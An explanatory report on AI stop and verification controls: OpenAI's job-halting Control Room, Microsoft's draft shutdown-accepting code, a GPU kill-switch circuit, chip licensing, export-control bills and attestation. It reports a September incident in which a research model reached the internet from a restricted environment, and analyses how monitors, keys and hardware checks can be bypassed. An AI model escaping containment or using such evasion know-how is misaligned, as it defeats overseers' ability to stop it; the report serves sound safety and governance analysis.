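In November 2026, OpenAI announced a control that can stop individual jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running models across the company's research infrastructure and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes the other protections used alongside it, including isolated environments for models in research and close monitoring of models that staff use.

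凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops a training job. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a possible problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on how serious the risk seems. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't.

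This is a software control, but the check happens outside the model, and stopping the model does not depend on its compliance. The design also fails closed, so if Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default until the service returns. This default covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, its most capable ones, and the company is extending it to other research.

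Under the machinery standards, Control Room most resembles a category 2 stop, because the chips keep their power. Leaving the power on may matter less for a model than for a press, since a model that cannot produce output cannot take any new action. But programs that the job started earlier may keep running, and Control Room's permission check affects them only if they request more output from the model.

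Control Room may also be less strict than ISO 13850 about restarting. After an outage, jobs can presumably continue as soon as the service returns, without anyone approving each one. That makes sense after an ordinary fault, but if someone caused the outage deliberately, a separate restart step would give staff time to find out why.

### Seventeen more actions

The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the software caches recent permission checks instead of checking with Control Room every time. OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop. An agent that acts every two seconds could take about 17 more actions during the delay, and a thousand such agents in one job could take about 17,000. Whether this is tolerable depends on the actions, since 17 more web searches would rarely matter but a single command can delete a database.

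Stopping time is counted only from when a person or program decides to stop the job. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached the internet from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

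At one action every two seconds, an agent could take up to 540 actions in those first 18 minutes and about 4,500 more before the manual stop. If a 35-second halt had begun as soon as the person acknowledged the alert, the total would have been about 557. An instantaneous halt would have prevented only 3% of those 557 actions. Faster detection and a reliable link between the alert and the stop would have prevented many more.

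Human review can also take longer than the halt itself. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The same agent could take 900 actions in that time. Pausing the job before investigating would prevent those actions, and a job paused by mistake could then continue. OpenAI already stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

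The September failure is also a reason for regular drills. Factory staff can test an emergency stop by pressing the button and watching the machine. OpenAI could similarly have a harmless job trigger an alert, then measure the time until the job's last action. Testing only the final step, from the stop command to the refusal, could miss a fault like the one in September.

### A model that accepts shutdown

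Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct instead sets out how a model should behave. According to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026), the 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) notes that it applies to the company's in-house AI. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

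When a stop control relies on the model itself, developers train the model to comply, and the stop works only if that training succeeded and still holds when someone needs it. This is the weakest kind of software control because the model has to stop itself. Nobody can trace a circuit in the model to confirm that it will comply. Developers can test it in many situations, but it may behave differently in one they didn't think of.

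Requiring a model to accept shutdown is still worthwhile, because a model that does so has no reason to interfere with an external stop. It can also finish safely, for example by closing files it is halfway through changing or putting down what a robot is holding. The operator can first ask the model to stop, then use the external control if it doesn't.

### A circuit in the GPU

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton University, proposes a stop circuit built into the GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. The circuit has no software interface. Forzani argues that software safeguards operate in the same layer as the models they are supposed to limit, so a capable enough adversary could get around them.

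A monitor outside the GPU decides when to stop it and sends a 64-byte trigger. A circuit watches for the trigger in data on its way to the GPU's memory, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the model. The circuit uses a secret key stored on the chip to check that the trigger is genuine, and a counter to check that it isn't an old trigger that someone recorded and sent again. If the trigger passes both checks, the circuit disables the GPU's computation or slows it down.

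Checking a trigger takes about 1,376 clock cycles, which is less than a millionth of a second on a chip running at 1.5 GHz. This doesn't include the time the monitor needs to notice a problem. Forzani tested the circuit in hardware descriptions of two GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, both far simpler than a data-centre chip. In these tests, the circuit accepted genuine triggers and rejected repeated ones. The thesis also explores encoding the trigger in ordinary sentences, which Forzani says needs more work.

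The circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. On a chip of 800 square millimetres, that is a square less than 0.03 millimetres wide. Its small size keeps the cost down but makes the circuit hard to inspect, even with Huang's infrared method.

Even a correctly built circuit depends on the monitor, because the GPU keeps running if the monitor misses a problem and a harmless job stops if it raises a false alarm. Operators also have to trust whoever puts the key on the chip and whoever holds the matching key, because anyone with that matching key can send a valid trigger. With this design, operators therefore rely less on the operating system and more on the monitor and the people who manage the keys.

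The trigger is a toggle, like a mute button, so a second valid trigger presumably turns the computation back on. Whoever sends the trigger therefore needs to know the GPU's current state. Separate "stop" and "resume" commands would remove that need.

| Control | What carries out the stop | What may keep running | If the control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's draft code | The model, because of its training | Everything, if the model does not comply | The model continues |
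| OpenAI's Control Room | Software that refuses the job's next request | The chips, other jobs, programs the job started earlier | Model output stops |
| Forzani's circuit | Logic inside the GPU | Other chips, programs on other machines | The GPU probably continues, because it stops only when a valid trigger arrives |
| Cutting the servers' power | A switch or circuit breaker | Copies and programs on other servers | The servers continue |

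Of these four controls, only Control Room is designed to stop the model when the control itself breaks down. A chip could do something similar if it needed regular permission to keep running, for example through a licence that expires.

### The cost of stopping by mistake

A control that stops the model whenever something goes wrong will also stop it for faults that have nothing to do with the model. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. A false stop of three hours wastes $60,000, plus any work since the run last saved its progress. A large AI company can afford this occasionally. According to eWeek, OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, so false stops may be a fairly small part of the total cost of safety.

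False stops are more serious when people depend on the system. If a hospital uses a model to pass on urgent test results, an unnecessary shutdown could delay treatment. Failing closed is therefore easier to justify for research than for a public service, unless the service has a backup. OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralised system with its own way of withdrawing a model, according to 凤凰网.

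Frequent false stops can weaken a control, because staff may look for ways to exempt their own jobs. Stopping one job at a time reduces this problem because each mistake disrupts less work. If a mistake only delays one researcher by an hour, staff can reasonably stop a job on weak evidence, but few would shut down an entire data centre on the same evidence.

### Who may press the button

Anyone standing near a factory machine can press its emergency stop without a password. This works because a person has to be there to press it, and an unnecessary stop usually does much less harm than an injury. Nobody has to be there to use a remote stop for AI systems. If it accepted commands from anyone, a competitor or a hostile government could shut down thousands of chips from another country.

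Requiring a secret key, as Forzani's circuit does, prevents strangers from stopping the chips. But the person with the key may be asleep or may have lost it, and a thief who steals it can stop the chips. Giving each chip a different key would limit the damage from one theft, as long as the operator doesn't store all the keys together. An operator could also require two people to approve a stop, but this would slow down a control that people need in a hurry. It seems better to let one authorised person stop a job and require two to restart it, because a delayed restart usually does less harm than a delayed stop.

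Governments may also want the power to stop an AI system. Goryachev (2026) points out in a personal blog post that OpenAI currently decides for itself when its systems shut down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would require powerful AI systems to have a shutdown capability and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The bill was still with a House committee in early September.

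Under such a law, an official could order the company to stop the system, and the company's staff would use their own controls, so the government would not necessarily hold a key. This avoids creating another key for someone to steal, but the stop then depends on how quickly the staff act and whether they are willing to obey. A company that disputed the order might go to court first. Officials would also need some way to confirm that the model had stopped, including any copies on servers they didn't know about.

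## Off-switches built into AI chips

Forzani's circuit stops a GPU only if a valid trigger reaches it, and a thief can block the trigger by running the chip offline in a shielded room. Chip licensing instead lets a chip run only while it holds a current, signed permission, so whoever issues the permissions can turn it off by not renewing them. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls this a "deadman's switch", like the handle a train driver must hold to keep the train moving.

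*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares a licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. When the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets another licence. One proposed use is in chips exported to countries where thieves or smugglers might divert them.

### One licence cycle

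Licensing relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a message using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, but cannot use that key to produce a new signature. The authority keeps the private key secret, and the chip needs only the public key.

A signature alone does not stop a replay attack, in which someone records a genuine licence and presents it again. The chip therefore has to tie each licence to a number it has never used before. In Petrie's design, the cycle works as follows:

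1. When the power comes on, the chip's usage allowance is zero, and the operations that the licence controls are blocked.
2. The chip generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it out.
3. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the authority. If the authority approves, it signs the nonce and returns the result as a licence.
4. The chip checks the signature against its public key and its current nonce. If both match, it adds a specified amount to its allowance.
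5. Each controlled operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, these operations stop until another licence arrives.

An old licence fails at the fourth step because it contains an old nonce. The nonces are 128 bits long, and Petrie estimates a chance of about one in 10^25 that a new nonce matches one from any of 36 trillion earlier licences.

The allowance is a set number of operations, so a licence that covers one day at full speed lasts four days at a quarter of that speed. An authority can't stop a chip until the allowance runs out, and Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't shut down a data centre. Licensing is therefore a poor emergency stop compared with OpenAI's Control Room, which takes at most 35 seconds. It is better suited to countering theft and smuggling, where the aim is to make a chip useless over months or years.

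The allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off, so a thief cannot unplug a licensed chip and use the remaining allowance elsewhere. But after a power cut, an honest operator cannot resume work until new licences arrive. Petrie suggests sending them by satellite or on storage devices if the network is down too.

### Licensing through a firmware update

The quickest way to introduce licensing is to put the check in the chip's firmware. Petrie (2024) estimated in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* that existing AI chips could support this within a year if they had three fairly common security features. Firmware verification makes the chip reject code that its maker has not signed, so an owner cannot simply install a version without the licence check. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older version that predates the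 check. Secure non-volatile memory keeps data when the power is off, so a chip could use it to record the licences it has already accepted.

This is still a software control, and its strength depends on the chip accepting only the maker's code. An attacker who bypasses that one safeguard, perhaps by disturbing the chip's voltage while it verifies the firmware, could remove the licence requirement.

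*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends periodic authorisation through firmware, but accepts that this would not give perfect security. The aim is to supplement ordinary export controls and reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work. That standard seems reasonable for smuggling, where each disabled chip is a gain, but weaker for preventing a single dangerous training run.

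Petrie's 2024 proposal presents firmware licensing partly as preparation for a stronger version built into hardware. Both would need the same laws and the same process for approving licences, so governments could set these up while engineers designed the chips. Chipmakers might also have an incentive to cooperate, because licensing could let them sell to customers whom export restrictions would otherwise exclude.

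### Thousands of security blocks

The 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block has its own random number generator, signature checker and usage allowance, and goes through the licence cycle independently.

Each block also performs a small operation that the chip needs. It might add numbers, or send data left if the first bit of an address is 0 and right if it is 1. Without a valid licence, the block stops doing this, and calculations that depend on it fail. An attacker cannot just cut the block out, because the chip would lose the operation as well as the licence check.

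The blocks do not rely on anything outside themselves, so the on-chip controller that collects the nonces and returns the licences does not have to be secure. Malware that took over this controller could stop the chip by withholding licences, but it could not forge one.

Petrie hardwires the public key into each block when the chip is made. Petrie's main design has no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract, unlike Forzani's circuit, which stores a secret key.

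### Size, speed and readiness

The circuitry that checks signatures would make up most of each block and takes about 9,000 logic gates. Counting roughly four transistors per gate, Petrie estimates just under 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. This estimate is based on transistor counts, and a finished layout might need more space for wiring.

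Petrie gives no figure for the effect on speed, but suggests placing the blocks where signals have time to spare, so that the extra circuitry does not slow the rest of the chip. Designers have a lot of freedom to do this, because a block can control almost any operation that the chip needs. Engineers would still have to measure the effect in a real design, where even a small slowdown could matter more than the lost area.

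Each chip also has to send out its nonces. Petrie estimates that they total about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that sending them may worry operators of data centres kept off the internet, who could suspect that the chip is leaking other data. The estimate fits a chip with several hundred blocks. A chip with ten thousand blocks and 128-bit nonces would send 160 kilobytes per cycle, which is still small for a network but leaves more room to hide a stolen key.

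The paper presents a design but no prototype. Compact signature checkers and random number generators already exist, and chip designers routinely add circuits from other companies, so the blocks need no new manufacturing process. But fitting thousands of the blocks into a leading AI chip would take considerable work from its designer. Petrie expects hardware to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace older chips.

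### Why more blocks cost an attacker more

An attacker usually needs to find only one weakness. Petrie's design is meant to reverse this advantage, because an attacker who defeats one block gains almost nothing while the others still work.

One attack uses a focused ion beam, a tool that can cut and rebuild connections inside a chip. If each block needs one edit and each edit takes a minute, unlocking 10,000 blocks would take about a week of continuous work per chip. Petrie's main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips. At this rate, unlocking that many would take about 190 years with one machine and almost two years with a hundred.

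The attacker also has to make every edit without damaging the chip. If each edit works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of completing all 10,000 is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. At a success rate of 99.99%, about 37% of the chips survive, so the protection depends heavily on how precise the attacker's tools are. Petrie notes that the features on advanced AI chips are smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve, and recommends putting the licence check right next to the operation it controls, so that a slip is likely to break something.

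An attacker who unlocked only part of a chip might be able to use just that part. Chip makers already commonly sell GPUs with a few faulty cores turned off. Petrie writes that an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks, which is easier than disabling all of them.

Attackers can also try to make a circuit skip a check by briefly disturbing its voltage or hitting it with a laser. Such glitches are unreliable, so causing thousands at the same moment should be much harder than causing one. Random delays in each block would make the glitches even harder to synchronise. A tamper-responsive enclosure around the whole chip could add another barrier.

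Petrie's analysis mainly considers attacks by a secret project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. Defending against a government working openly is a more ambitious goal, because the government may have better tools, undisclosed ways to break the cryptography, or people inside the factory.

Redundancy can also harm the legitimate owner, who needs the blocks to work. If one block in a million developed a fault that stopped it from accepting licences, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one such fault. Petrie thinks designers can manage this with the methods they already use for other parts of a chip.

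### Stolen keys, shared flaws and older chips

An attacker who steals the private key can sign licences that the blocks will accept, without tampering with the blocks themselves. Because the public key is hardwired, nobody can alter it on a finished chip, so the authority cannot replace it after a theft. Petrie recommends storing the keys in dedicated security hardware and using different keys for different batches, so that one stolen key unlocks only some of the chips.

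Losing the keys would be just as serious. If someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Keeping backups in several places reduces this risk, but it also creates more copies that could be stolen.

Ten thousand identical blocks also share any mistake in their design. If a sequence of signals caused the allowance to jump instead of fall, the same sequence might work on every block, and an attacker could use it without physically editing the chip. The attack on the iSight's light relied on a shared flaw of this kind.

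Petrie proposes combining several independently designed types of block on the same chip, so that an attacker would have to find a flaw in each type. Designers could also use formal verification, the kind of mathematical proof that Apple applied to its exclaves' kernel. Some blocks could use different signature methods in case one method turns out to be breakable, for example by a quantum computer.

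One variant uses no cryptography. The maker stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the authority a copy. To request a licence, the block picks 50 positions at random, and a valid licence contains the bits stored there. Each licence reveals its bits to anyone watching, so after about 100 licences an observer could know half the secret and would have to guess around 25 of the 50 bits to forge the next one. Petrie estimates that trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) combinations at one per second would take about a year.

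That estimate looks optimistic if the attacker can get a new request after each wrong guess. Some requests will, by chance, contain mostly positions the attacker already knows, so about 1.8 million attempts should be enough on average, which would take weeks. These blocks are meant to supplement the main design, so the weakness matters only if the other types have also failed.

A dishonest designer or factory could add a way to bypass the blocks. Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips, but Dorschel and colleagues found that some altered cells can look exactly like the originals. An inspector would also have to confirm that no route through the chip avoids the blocks, since an attacker could rewrite a program to use only such a route.

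Off-switches built into new chips cannot disable chips that companies have already sold, including those smuggled to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips there in 2024. A firmware update could add licensing to some older chips, but only if the owner installs it, and a smuggler has good reason not to install it.

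### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips such a scheme would cover, opposes off-switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argues in a 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so someone who took control of a switch could do a lot of harm.

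Reber's main technical argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that one weakness cannot shut down the whole system, and a permanent switch in the chip would undermine that protection. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, governments and companies worked together to remove them, and Reber considers it perverse to add a weakness deliberately.

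The post also draws on the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws, and government access made people trust the chip less. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, makes the same comparison to argue against the separate US bill on shutting down AI systems.

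The objection still partly applies to Petrie's design. The design has no single circuit for a hacker to attack, but the signing key is a single point of failure unless several parties share control of it. Someone who steals the key can turn chips on, which defeats the purpose of the switch but does not put a hospital out of action. To turn chips off, an attacker would have to stop licences from arriving, for example by destroying the keys or blocking the network for longer than the allowance lasts.

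The Clipper comparison fits less well, because Clipper gave access to private messages and a licence block does not need to read any data. It still supports Reber's point about trust, since buyers may avoid a chip that a foreign government can disable, even if the mechanism works perfectly. Reber's warnings about "secret" backdoors would not apply to a published design that customers knew about before buying. The risk to scanners and radar would be smaller if licensing covered only chips for AI data centres.

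Nvidia's promise that its chips have no kill switch is partly a promise about the company's own conduct. If a chip accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, Nvidia could presumably add a licence check through an update, as Petrie proposed in 2024. An owner can decline the update but may then miss security fixes.

### A switch that binds its owner

Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer being able to brake a car remotely after selling it, if the dealer thinks the buyer should not be on the road. Reber accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone because they are optional and the user controls them.

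The main difference between a chip licence and a microphone switch is that the switch serves the device's owner. The owner of a Librem 5 phone can slide the switch to turn the microphone off, or leave it alone. The switch protects the owner from malware, the maker and anyone else who might turn the microphone back on. People who ask whether they can trust such a switch want to know whether it will work as they intend.

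A chip licence can stop the owner from using the chip. When a government asks whether it can trust the licence, it is asking whether the chip will stay off even when its owner wants to run it. A physical disconnect is attractive on a phone because no software can override it. Reber objects to this same property in a GPU, calling it "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

The design therefore has to withstand tampering by the owner, among others. The owner is difficult to defend against because they have the chip, plenty of time and perhaps a strong financial motive. Designers of recording lights for AI glasses face the same problem with wearers.

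The two interests sometimes coincide. A data-centre operator may welcome a licence that makes stolen chips worthless, just as phone owners welcome a lock that deters thieves. The licence restricts the owner only when somebody else holds the signing key. If the operator held it, the licence would serve the owner as a microphone switch does.

### Who signs the licences

Petrie leaves open who should decide, but mentions national regulators and countries that belong to an international agreement. Either choice gives the signers power over everyone who depends on the chips. A country that runs its hospitals or armed forces on licensed chips could lose the use of those chips in a diplomatic dispute, without anyone sending a command.

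Suspicion of built-in controls already affects trade. After the US lifted export restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chips contained backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied that they did. A public licensing scheme would confirm such fears, and some buyers would probably turn to other suppliers.

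One reply is to require several independent parties to sign. Petrie suggests this mainly as a defence against theft, because a thief would have to steal several keys. It also prevents one government from issuing licences alone. But the number of signatures required affects how easily the parties can turn chips off as well as on. With five key holders, the possibilities include:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs to run chips | Refusals that stop the chips |
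|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If all five key holders must sign, stealing enough keys is hard, but any one holder can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, the other four can't cut off any holder, but a single thief or dissenting government can keep the chips running. Requiring three of the five signatures is a compromise, though it protects a country that holds one key only if that country can count on at least two other holders to sign.

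A country could be certain of not being cut off only if its own signature were enough to keep its chips running. It could then ignore the other parties, and the scheme would no longer limit it. Sharing the keys can spread the power to stop chips, but an off-switch works only if someone can use it against an unwilling owner.

The signing would also have to be automatic, because a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, would need about 230,000 signatures a second. The parties could not consider each request, so in practice they would agree on rules and let computers apply them. The software that applies the rules would need as much protection as the keys, because an attacker who altered it could obtain genuine licences without stealing the keys.

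### The Chip Security Act

The most advanced U.S. legislation on chip controls has moved away from off-switches. This bill, the Chip Security Act, is meant to combat smuggling, chiefly by making companies verify where exported AI chips are. The original version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), also ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Department of Commerce would have to require any of the mechanisms studied that the Secretary judged appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interpreted this as including a kill switch or deliberately degraded performance.

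Lawmakers then narrowed the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, noted at the time that the required mechanisms could not affect how chips function.

In June Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would disable or limit a chip outside an approved area. The amendment also exempts chips in the United States and chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres.

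The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, says it explicitly forbids kill switches. This overstates the June text, which says only that the section does not direct the government to require them. A company could still build one voluntarily, and the Commerce Department would keep its other export enforcement powers. The group's answer to the Clipper comparison is also specific to location checks, which it says need only a software update. The software-update point would not help defend Petrie's blocks, which would require new hardware.

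The industry has continued to oppose the tracking requirements even without an off-switch. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

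Some critics think the Act is too slow. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version gives the government a year to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original. Improved mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passes. The Commerce Department could act before these deadlines.

On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the final text of the defence bill. It would require businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The Chip Security Act is one of three export-control bills in the package, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The package was not yet law as of 9 December, but the newspaper expected Congress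 to pass it within days.

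## Proving that AI chips are off or used as declared

An off-switch gives its key holders power over another country's chips, and many governments would reject that. A less intrusive arrangement would let each government keep control of its own chips and prove to others that they are switched off or doing only work an agreement allows. This is difficult because the other governments don't hold the chips, and the owner doesn't want outsiders to see the models, data and code on them.

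*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting deadlock. States competing over AI are reluctant to restrict themselves unless they know their rivals are doing the same, but the openness needed to show this could give away the technology. An inspector trusted by both sides could look at everything and report only whether the owner had kept the rules, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers would trust that far.

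### Why "off" is easier to check

A chip without power cannot compute. To confirm that a chip is off, an inspector only has to check that it is where the owner says it is and that no current reaches it, without learning anything about the owner's models. The inspector can disconnect the power cable, seal the connector and point a camera at it. A meter on the building's power supply provides a second check, since 10,000 Nvidia H100s use about 10 megawatts when running. The owner might still move the real chips elsewhere and leave empty cases behind, so the inspector also has to look inside some of the cases.

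A chip that is switched on but idle needs closer watching than one that is off, because it could start work at any moment. It is harder still to verify that a chip is doing only permitted work, because training a model and running a finished one both consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that each chip on its own may appear to be doing standard calculations. A developer could claim to use 80% of a data centre for answering users and 20% for training, while using all of it for one large training run.

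*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore requires an operator to power off its chips if the available methods cannot give enough assurance about how it is using them. Inspectors must then keep verifying that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider a complete shutdown reliable even when other monitoring leaves doubts, because chips in one building share a power supply that the operator can cut at a single point. But a shutdown also stops the chips' useful work, so states have a strong reason to look for ways to verify what chips are doing while they run.

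### What a signed statement proves

One way is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about what it is or what it is running. Modern processors can run code in a trusted execution environment, which is isolated from the main operating system much as Apple's exclaves are. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, it also keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only for a computation. Nvidia's H100 has one. In simplified form, attestation works as follows:

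1. The maker puts a private key into the chip at the factory and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the firmware and software it loads. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the hash together with the random number and returns the result.
5. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hash with a list of approved software.

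As in chip licensing, the random number prevents the owner from replaying an old statement. The owner can keep its secrets private, because the verifier receives a hash instead of the code. Somebody still has to examine the code behind each approved hash, but that doesn't have to be the rival government.

A valid signature shows only that the signer had the private key. The verifier has to assume that the key never left the chip, that the maker kept no copy, and that the chip computes the hash correctly. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines used equipment costing under $1,000 to undermine attestation on Intel and AMD server processors and, through it, Nvidia's protection for GPUs, according to The Hacker News (2025).

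This result is serious for treaties, but it contradicts little that the makers had promised. That April, Petrie and Aarne had noted that Nvidia did not claim to protect against sophisticated physical tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND report that found the H100's security features were designed for clouds where several customers share hardware, and do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack. A government verifying a rival's chips has to assume that the owner has the machines, a good laboratory and plenty of time.

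Attestation also covers only the software that the owner chooses to report. Petrie and Aarne note that it makes records harder to falsify but does not stop a developer from running something else without any record. The verifier therefore has to account for every chip at all times and treat a gap in the records as suspicious. Scale is another difficulty because large training runs use thousands of chips, and in early 2025 Nvidia's early-access version worked only within one server. Ansari described a similar limitation in April 2026 but relied on a year-old source, so this information may be out of date.

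Mathematical proofs could in principle remove the need to trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else, and it needs no special hardware. But IFP, a US think tank, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Another method, which needs less computation, is to save hashes of the chip's memory at random moments during training. An auditor can later ask for the full memory contents from those moments, check that they match the hashes, and rerun the training steps in between. This gives good evidence of what the chip computed, but it reveals the model to the auditor.

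### A second processor in a sealed box

With flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), auditing is meant to happen inside the device. A small guarantee processor would sit next to the AI accelerator and inspect data and instructions on their way in and out. Both would be in an enclosure with sensors that detect attempts to open it. The guarantee processor could then sign a claim such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computing to train" without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model.

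Petrie and Aarne work out how such a claim could cover many chips. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its own accelerator has performed and attaches its list of counts whenever it sends data to another chip. The recipient adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the highest count for each one. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A running total could count A's work twice and reach 5,000, but separate entries give the correct 3,000. For a million chips, the list would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data they already exchange.

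The developer might still hide earlier work by saving a half-trained model and later presenting it as new outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor check where large inputs come from, or that the system delay them. If each run could use at most 10^26 operations and outside data were delayed by three months, a developer who split 10^27 operations of training into ten runs would spend more than two years waiting.

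How the enclosure should respond to being opened depends on the purpose. At a minimum, it would erase the private key, so the chip could no longer sign claims. It could also destroy the accelerator, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. Petrie and Aarne argue that evidence of tampering is enough for verifying past use, but that a promise about future use requires the chip to stop working after tampering. Otherwise the owner could sign the agreement and later remove the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

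### Heat, repairs and trust in the factory

An enclosure for an AI chip is much harder to build than one for a payment terminal. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and this heat must pass through the wall that keeps attackers out. If the wall sits between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne propose a metal-coated foam that lets air through without leaving a straight path for an attacker's tool. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the box could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

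Repairs create another conflict, because a box that technicians can open is also easier for an attacker to open. If each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, a box of 72 chips, the number in one of Nvidia's current racks, has only about a 2.5% chance of getting through the year without a failure. Designers could include spare chips and leave the broken ones inside, which is simpler in some network layouts than in others. Small boxes avoid most of the problem, and an attacker who breaks into one reaches fewer chips, but engineers have to fit them tightly around each model of accelerator.

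Both sides also have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne recommend publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The comparison would help less if a factory swapped in cells that look like the originals. They also suggest putting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each box and acting on the output that at least two of them share. Any country that distrusted one factory could then rely on the other two, although a faulty or malicious processor might still disrupt work.

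Encrypting the traffic between boxes would also take computing power. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would need the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's capacity. Dedicated circuits could reduce this load.

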